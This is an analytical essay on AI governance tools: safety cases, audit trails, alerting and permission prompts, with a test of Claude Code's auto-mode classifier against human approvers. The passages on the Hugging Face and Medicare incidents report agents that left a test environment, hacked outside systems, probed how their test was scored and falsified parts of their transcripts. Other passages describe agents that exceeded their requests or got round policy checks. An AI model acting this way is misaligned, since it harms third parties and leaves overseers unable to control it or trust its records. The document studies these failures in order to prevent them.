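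They divide safety work into four kinds. The short definitions in *Smoke Screen Safety*, a post by a critic of their theory, apply easily to the software firm. Social safety work affirms that people value safety and are achieving it, as when a manager opens a meeting with a reminder to be careful with agents. Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, and includes the firm's certificate. Administrative safety work sets and follows rules, such as a policy on who may issue keys. Physical safety work changes the working environment, for instance by moving customers' data to a database the agent cannot reach.

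The critic objects that safety is about helping people to tackle risk, not about any of these four kinds of work. The objection has some merit, since teaching an engineer to recognise a dangerous request may prevent more harm than changing the environment or the rules. The four kinds are still useful for sorting what a company buys. Most of what governance tools produce is demonstrated or administrative work, while a block on dangerous commands counts as physical work because it changes what the agent can do.

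Rae and Provan suggest that safety work can be useful even when it prevents no harm. It maintains the outside confidence that an organisation needs to operate, and it may help the organisation make sense of safety when the facts are uncertain.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied what safety staff do in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals monthly for six months about their tasks and the purpose of each, and an embedded researcher observed the professionals for more than 240 hours. The researchers then sorted the tasks into the four kinds.

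The safety professionals worked mainly on administrative, demonstrated and social safety, and the study reports that they did no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and they did not draw on safety research. Line managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice.

The study followed only twelve people, and the researchers sorted what they saw into categories from a theory that two of them had developed. All twelve were safety professionals. An engineer who puts a guard on a machine also does physical safety work, so a company may be doing such work even if its safety professionals are not. The finding about authority may matter most for AI. A compliance officer can usually buy logging software and write a policy, but taking away an agent's key slows somebody else's project and needs that person's manager to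 agree.

### Why process stands in for outcome

The statistics of rare failures show why organisations find it so hard to measure safety itself.

Suppose an AI agent makes 300 decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The run therefore rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly 1 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate that makes 1,000 decisions a day would fail about ten times a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of decisions, so the firm would need about 30,000 decisions without a failure to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

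Proving that a tool helps takes even more data. Suppose it cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a large improvement by any standard. A researcher compares decisions made with the tool and decisions made without it. She wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of decisions she needs in each group is

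*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.001, *p*₂ is 0.0005, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. The result is roughly 47,000 decisions in each group, or 94,000 altogether. A firm whose agents make 100 decisions a day would need more than two and a half years, and would probably replace the AI model before the comparison was finished.

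On average, the group without the tool would have 47 failures and the group with it 23 or 24. If both failure rates were ten times lower, each group would need about 470,000 decisions, and the expected total would again be about 70 failures. Proving that a tool halves a rare harm therefore requires about 70 instances of the harm, however rare it is. A firm might accept that many mislabelled invoices, but nobody would run the experiment for fatal misdiagnoses, and a single deployer would hardly ever have enough cases.

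Common errors are much easier to study than rare ones. Showing that a tool lowers an error rate from 20 to 10 per cent takes about 200 decisions with the tool and 200 without it. To study rare dangers, firms can plant dangerous commands in a test environment and count how many the tool blocks. This only measures how well the tool handles planted commands, so firms must still judge how closely those resemble real ones.

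Evidence of process is easier to gather. A firm can confirm in an afternoon that an engineer approved each of last month's 5,000 risky commands. Power notes that auditors have traditionally given opinions on management processes, partly because effectiveness is so hard to establish. He also describes regulators who inspect an organisation less if they think well of its control systems, so good evidence of process can bring lighter supervision.

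Evidence of process is still useful, but how useful depends on how reliably the process affects the outcome. If an inspector confirms that an agent holds no key to customers' data, the firm hardly needs to study 94,000 decisions to conclude that the agent will not delete that data with its own access. The 5,000 approvals are much weaker evidence until someone tests whether the engineer notices bad commands.

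### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression, most probably after overflowing during the refuelling.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident. Military regulations made such documents compulsory in 2002. In 2009 the British government published *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry in which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined how the Nimrod's safety case was produced. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000.

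The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found that BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was among them. The company nevertheless gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed the work off without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read them carefully and later classed H73 as "tolerable".

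The file recorded the hazard that probably killed the crew, but three organisations failed to act on it. Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety".

This fits Rae and Provan well, because the people involved had a signed document in place of knowledge about the aircraft. Many of them also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even 30 years without any accident of this kind would have shown only that the whole fleet's annual chance of one was below about 10 per cent, assuming the aircraft never aged or changed. BAE Systems' predecessor had added the permanent refuelling equipment, the most likely source of the fuel, only in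 about 1989, so the record for that part of the hazard was about half as long as people thought.

Power's account fits this case less closely. BAE Systems' concealment of the open hazards looks like managing secondary risk. But *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, offers another explanation for the ministry's failures. The military logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years while repeatedly reorganising, and the Nimrod team also had to support operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. A former senior RAF officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The managers neglected the safety case because savings and reorganisation took up their attention, which is different from writing it to protect themselves. A missed savings target could also count as a secondary risk, but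 then the concept would explain almost any failure.

The paperwork did not protect the people who produced it. The Review significantly criticised ten people, partly because the records showed what they had signed and what they had failed to do. Such documents can still be useful as a defence, because most failures never lead to a long inquiry with access to the records. This one did because 14 people had died.

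Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, and in 2017 he called safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", to stop their writers from assuming that the aircraft was safe, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, kept the method, and its manual on safety cases, *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

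### What a disaster can prove

Investigators choose such cases after the event, which limits what the cases can show. Suppose 1,000 organisations run dangerous equipment, 800 with safety cases done only as paperwork and 200 with careful ones. If care makes no difference and each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, there will be about ten disasters, eight of them in organisations with paperwork safety cases. An investigator would find such safety cases in 80 per cent of disasters, although they had caused none of them. If careful safety cases instead halved the risk, the share would be eight out of nine, or 89 per cent. A handful of disasters is too few to distinguish 80 per cent from 89, so studying them could not show whether careful safety cases reduce risk.

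Haddon-Cave's finding about XV230 is stronger than a correlation of this kind because he followed one hazard through the file and identified where somebody should have stopped it. His wider claim about safety cases is more open to the objection. He supports it with similar criticisms that witnesses made to the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, another accident inquiry. The Review's other comparisons, such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, are also disasters. He includes no organisations that had equally poor paperwork but no accident.

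Safety researchers have made a similar complaint about their own field. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that safety science is stagnating because it lacks empirical progress, and that it should study ordinary work instead of accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli (2020) treats how, when and to what extent safety cases meet their intended needs as an open question. The average effect of such documents, good or bad, is therefore unknown.

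Evidence that safety cases work has a similar weakness. Zotov (2021) writes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that major accidents kept recurring in the North Sea oil industry until it introduced safety cases, and then ceased. This is a before-and-after comparison of rare events. If major accidents had happened once a decade on average, the chance of two decades without one would be about 14 per cent even if nothing had changed. Regulation is also rarely the only thing that changes in an industry over such a period.

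Zotov points to a difference that could reconcile the two stories. Offshore operators write the safety case while they are designing the installation, and they change the design to address the hazards they find. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case began when the aircraft was about 30 years old, and many of them already believed it was safe.

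## What audit trails can and cannot prevent

People usually read an audit trail after the action has begun, unlike a safety case, which is written at the design stage. The trail can still help them stop harm in progress, reverse an action or prevent the next failure, but each of these also requires something else, such as a person with the authority to switch off the agent. People may also be more careful beforehand if they expect someone to read the trail, an effect known as deterrence.

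### What a useful trail contains

In a 2026 article, ISACA distinguishes an audit trail from a transcript. For example, an internal AI assistant might correctly answer an employee's question about executive pay using data the employee had no right to see. If the company stores only the question and the answer, it has a transcript. The company can show that the exchange took place, but not what data the assistant retrieved, whether the employee was entitled to it or whether any policy check ran.

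ISACA calls the missing part the control path. To reconstruct it, an investigator needs to know who or what made the request, which data the system retrieved or refused, and which policies and access controls were in force. The trail must also identify the versions of the model, configuration and data in use then, because the company may have updated them before anyone investigates.

Agents need longer records because they carry out chains of actions. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task. Developers should therefore log the agent's tool calls, their results, and its reasoning,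 including the plans it rejected. Bengio and colleagues also warn that logs can contain sensitive data and need protection.

For the software firm whose agent deleted a car-rental business's bookings, a useful trail might look like this:

| Part of the trail | Entry for the deletion | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Clean up unused storage", with the employee's name and the time | Whether anyone asked for a deletion |
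| Retrieved data | The list of volumes the agent read, last updated in March | Whether the agent relied on old information |
| Tool call | The full command, the key and the cloud provider's reply | What exactly the agent deleted |
| Policy check | The rule against deleting customer data, with the result "passed" | Whether the rule ran, and why it failed |
| Approval | The engineer's name, the text he saw and how long he took | Whether he could have known whose data it was |
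| Versions | The model, instructions and settings in use that night | Whether the same failure could happen again |
| Protection against alteration | A digital signature on each entry | Whether anyone changed the record later |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes that such a record is sufficient if an auditor can use it to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. On compliance, the auditor may find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record cannot settle the matter. The paper proves that if a policy depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a firm requires an engineer's approval for every deletion but its log does not record approvals, the log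 cannot show whether anyone followed the rule, however many entries it has.

The context an auditor needs includes failed attempts. In the paper's example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, and that the agent then changed the text and got a person's approval. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

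Nian and colleagues also rank protection against alteration on four levels. At the lowest level, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, a hash-chained log links each entry to the one before it through a code computed from its contents, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders check the record without relying on the company's system. None of these protections ensures that an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

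The paper's experiments suggest that keeping good records adds little delay. They tested a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the result. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The signed records were a by-product and did not stop the attacks.

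A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues infer that such projects are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but the scan did not examine the records. They also tried to identify which agent wrote each passage when the logs were missing, using statistical signals hidden in the text. With all agent identifiers removed, they attributed only 21 to 25 per cent of the text correctly, so a lost log is hard to replace. The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

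Their definition of auditability does not require violations to be discovered quickly. They measure how long discovery takes, but only as a diagnostic figure. An agent can therefore count as fully auditable even if nobody discovers its violations for months.

### Stopping harm in progress

Suppose the firm's agent starts cancelling valid bookings at a steady rate and would continue for 60 minutes if nobody stopped it. An alert sounds after 6 minutes, and the engineer on duty needs another 9 to find the cause and stop the agent. The cancellations end after 15 minutes, so the alert and the response prevent 75 per cent of them. If the firm had the same log but only reviewed it once a week, it would prevent none of them.

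In general, when harm accrues evenly,

share of harm avoided = 1 − (*d* + *r*) ÷ *T*

where *d* is the time until the alert, *r* is the time the response takes and *T* is how long the harm would otherwise last. If *d* + *r* is longer than *T*, the share is zero. A single irreversible action, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger, has a *T* close to zero and leaves nothing to avoid. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so even an alert within a minute would have come too late.

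Harm rarely accrues so evenly. If half of it falls in the first 5 minutes and the rest is spread over the following 55, the same alert and response avoid only 41 per cent of it. These percentages also hold only if the alert and response work every time. If the alert detects 80 per cent of such failures and staff stop the agent in only half of the cases it detects, the average reduction in harm in the original example falls from 75 to 30 per cent.

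False alarms are one reason staff might not act on an alert. At the 1.2 per cent rate that Nian and colleagues measured, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a day would set off 120 false alarms. If it also made one harmful call a day and the monitor caught it, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

An alert therefore needs a rule that recognises the harm, a person who is available and has the authority to act, and a working way to stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues recommend alerts based on audit data, but treat the ability to interrupt an agent as a separate principle. ISACA adds that in most companies nobody is clearly responsible for this job. Security staff write the policies, platform engineers run the infrastructure and application teams build the agents, and the control fails if any of them assumes that another team is responsible for it.

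### Reversing the action and learning from it

To reverse an action, the firm needs the earlier state of the data as well as a record of what changed. Suppose an agent wrongly alters 400 of the firm's 20,000 bookings over a weekend, while customers make hundreds of new ones. Restoring Friday's backup would repair the 400 but erase the new bookings. If the log contains the old and new values of each altered booking, engineers can correct those 400 and leave the rest alone. They can't do this with a log that contains only the entry "400 records updated". The firm also has to reverse the changes before people act on the wrong data, because restoring a car booking does little for a customer who has already cancelled her trip.

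To prevent the next failure, someone must find the cause of the last one and make a lasting change to the system, and others who run similar systems must hear about it. Serious failures are too rare for one firm to learn much about them from its own records. But if 500 firms use the same agent in the same way, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure a year, they will have about ten a year between them. If the first firm to find the cause tells the others, they can fix the problem before it causes a failure at their own firms.

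### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet, both against the rules of the environment. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents in a test, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. So this alert was not lost among false alarms. Stopping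 that test might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but it would have given OpenAI time to investigate.

Another alert on 5 July led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service. OpenAI says in its technical report that it repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not understand why the messages between agents mattered, although other staff had already seen them. OpenAI had fixed the software weaknesses it found but not the behaviour that had exposed them, and four days later the attack on Hugging Face began.

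Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about other activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and found several matching details, including the name of an OpenAI server that had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI learned of the link nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, so its records did nothing to limit the harm to Hugging Face during the three-day attack.

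The records later allowed outsiders to establish a good deal about what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than a thousand transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

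Such findings can guide a repair. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. It is now training models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task looks impossible. It is not yet known whether this works outside training.

OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

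A 30-minute response takes up less than 1 per cent of a three-day attack. In the example of the cancelled bookings, it would avoid only 40 per cent of the harm instead of 75 per cent, and it would come too late to stop a nine-second deletion. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to future incidents, because OpenAI had already used hindsight from this one to improve its monitoring.

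### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its older records and found an incident that nobody had noticed. On 18 June, an agent researching public medical spending had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files, but the government called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

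According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. The company waited another four weeks before telling the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. More detailed logs would not have shortened any of these delays, because nobody searched the records at first, OpenAI then held back what it had found, and its email went unread.

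OpenAI's records were still valuable, because without them there might have been no investigation. The agency itself had not detected the access, and Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it.

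OpenAI established from those records that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data. That lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the records are complete, because they would not show actions the system never logged.

The Medicare incident happened 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If someone at OpenAI had read the record that week, the company would have known of a clear case of an agent breaking into an outside system and had time to respond. Given the decision of 27 June, OpenAI may well not have acted on it.

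Large audit trails are expensive to search. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its AI models. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Most deployers could not afford such a search and would do better to decide in advance which events should raise an alert.

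Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. Kwon credited this monitoring with helping OpenAI report another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, down from a lag of twelve weeks, but it had not prevented the hack. The responsible Australian minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, which should make a repeat harder regardless of what OpenAI logs.

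### What aviation adds

Aviation is a good example of an industry that uses records to prevent harm. Airliners record flight data and cockpit sounds. Many aircraft share the same design and fly under similar rules, so the cause of one crash may endanger thousands of other flights.

The industry also collects reports of mistakes that did not end in a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report such mistakes confidentially.

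This use of records depends on independent investigators. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates the industry, so investigators can criticise the regulator as well as the airline or the manufacturer.

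Investigators must also share what they find. The Board publishes its reports and recommendations, and NASA removes identifying details from the confidential reports and puts many of them in a public database. If such a system had existed in 1974, TWA's pilots might have learned about the approach to Dulles from United's narrow escape.

People who report their own mistakes need protection, or they will keep quiet. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This encourages people to report near misses, but it does not protect them in cases of accidents or crimes.

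Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but engines, navigation and training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from these records. Even a good record may not prevent the next crash. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Data from its recorder showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing and the FAA warned pilots within two weeks, but the aircraft kept flying with the same software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

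AI companies meet these conditions only in part. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and published their findings. But they worked there by agreement with the company, and it could remove non-public information from their report. They also did not examine OpenAI's earlier incidents or its response. OpenAI has shared a good deal about both incidents, though it took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

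Protecting people who report problems may be harder. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and that other states have asked the company to preserve documents. Public authorities have good reason to investigate a break-in at another company, but an engineer who writes a frank note about a near miss may then be creating evidence against her employer or herself. Aviation handles this by protecting reports of honest mistakes and leaving accidents and crimes to the ordinary law.

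AI systems also change faster than aircraft. An airliner may fly for decades, but a company may replace an AI model within months, before others have time to learn from its failures. Some findings will remain useful after the model is replaced, such as OpenAI's discovery that its monitoring did not cover the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

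## What permission prompts and human approval prevent

A permission system intervenes before an AI acts, so it can prevent harm directly, which an audit trail rarely does. How much harm it prevents depends on the mechanism. A hard limit makes an action impossible, an automatic check blocks some actions, and a permission prompt leaves the decision to a person.

### Limits, checks and prompts

The software firm whose agent deleted a car-rental business's bookings could have set a hard limit by giving the agent credentials without access to the customer database. The bookings would then have been safe from that agent even if it misread its task and no engineer was watching. Programmers often get a similar effect with a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer where an agent can work without reaching the rest.

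Hard limits take effort to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Limits also don't prevent harm from the actions they allow. For example, an agent with permission to edit bookings can ruin them without deleting any. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked to do.

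Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic check called auto mode. Before the agent runs a risky type of command, a second AI model, the classifier, checks it against the user's request and a list of forbidden actions, such as mass deletion. The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviews those cases and allows most of the harmless ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

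Anthropic has also added "hard denies", rules against actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. These are not hard limits in the sense used here, because the classifier still has to recognise the action and the user can switch to another mode.

How much a permission prompt prevents depends on what the person sees and how closely she looks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in use show the raw command on a single line, while some ask only "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them.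 In 80 of the 105, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment measuring how well people review permission prompts.

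A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic tested the classifier on the same commands.

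The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
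| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5 per cent. Using both safeguards would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person who saw only those 116 requests might have checked them more carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. So people got worse with repetition, but this explains only a small part of the failure. Even if all the testers had refused as often as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused and 874 would still have approved. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of approving in their daily work, or did not understand the command.

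Had the commands been real, human approvers would have let through 910 dangerous ones, nearly eight times as many as the 116 the classifier would have let through. The deployer would have had a record of who authorised each of the 910, but no approver's name for any of the 116. Prompts like these fit the defensibility claim, that governance tools mainly improve the deployer's position after a failure.

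One reason for caution is that Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default on several subscription plans. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing if a command wiped the environment. An engineer working on her own company's live database would probably take more care, though she would have to refuse more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier. A high block rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions.

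People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). None of the participants worked in software. One group of 34 allowed or denied each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed over a day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group blocked 60 per cent of these. Without a phone call to the airport, which could have done little harm and which 30 of the 34 approved, the figure is 68 per cent.

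Yan's prompts described every action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions went beyond what was requested, so participants had reason to stay alert. In ordinary coding, a dangerous command may be one among hundreds of harmless commands. The stakes were also simulated, and most of the unrequested actions were less harmful than wiping a database. The two experiments' results are compatible, since people may be able to refuse a request they understand and still miss a dangerous command in a long series.

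### Approval in everyday use

An approval rate doesn't show how carefully people review permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of them, which Anthropic takes to suggest that many users click without thinking, but careful users could approve the same share. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful reviewer who refuses those 10 and another 20 that merely look odd approves 97 per cent. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous commands. Distinguishing between them requires testing them with commands known to be dangerous.

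Developers' own accounts support Anthropic's reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

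Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish causation. Still, it gives little reason to expect that making overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, will by itself get them to read the prompts.

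Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least roughly as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

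This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 20. If they flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones in total, the share of flagged sessions containing serious harm would be 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though auto mode had not reduced serious harm. I have no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages do not rule it out.

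The classifier performed worse in Anthropic's figures from March. It missed nine (17 per cent) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a code change, for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

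Outside tests of auto mode give mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to attack the classifier with invented scenarios, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version without Anthropic's involvement and found that it missed 81 per cent of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute this rate to the unusual workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's figures.

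The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented on the August results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially for attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which amounts to a hard limit.

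Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and wrote in March that auto mode does not replace it. This advice is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 13.6 per cent, unless careful review is quite different from answering a permission prompt.

### Who takes the blame

Approving an action makes a person responsible for it but does not necessarily give them much control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that the nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

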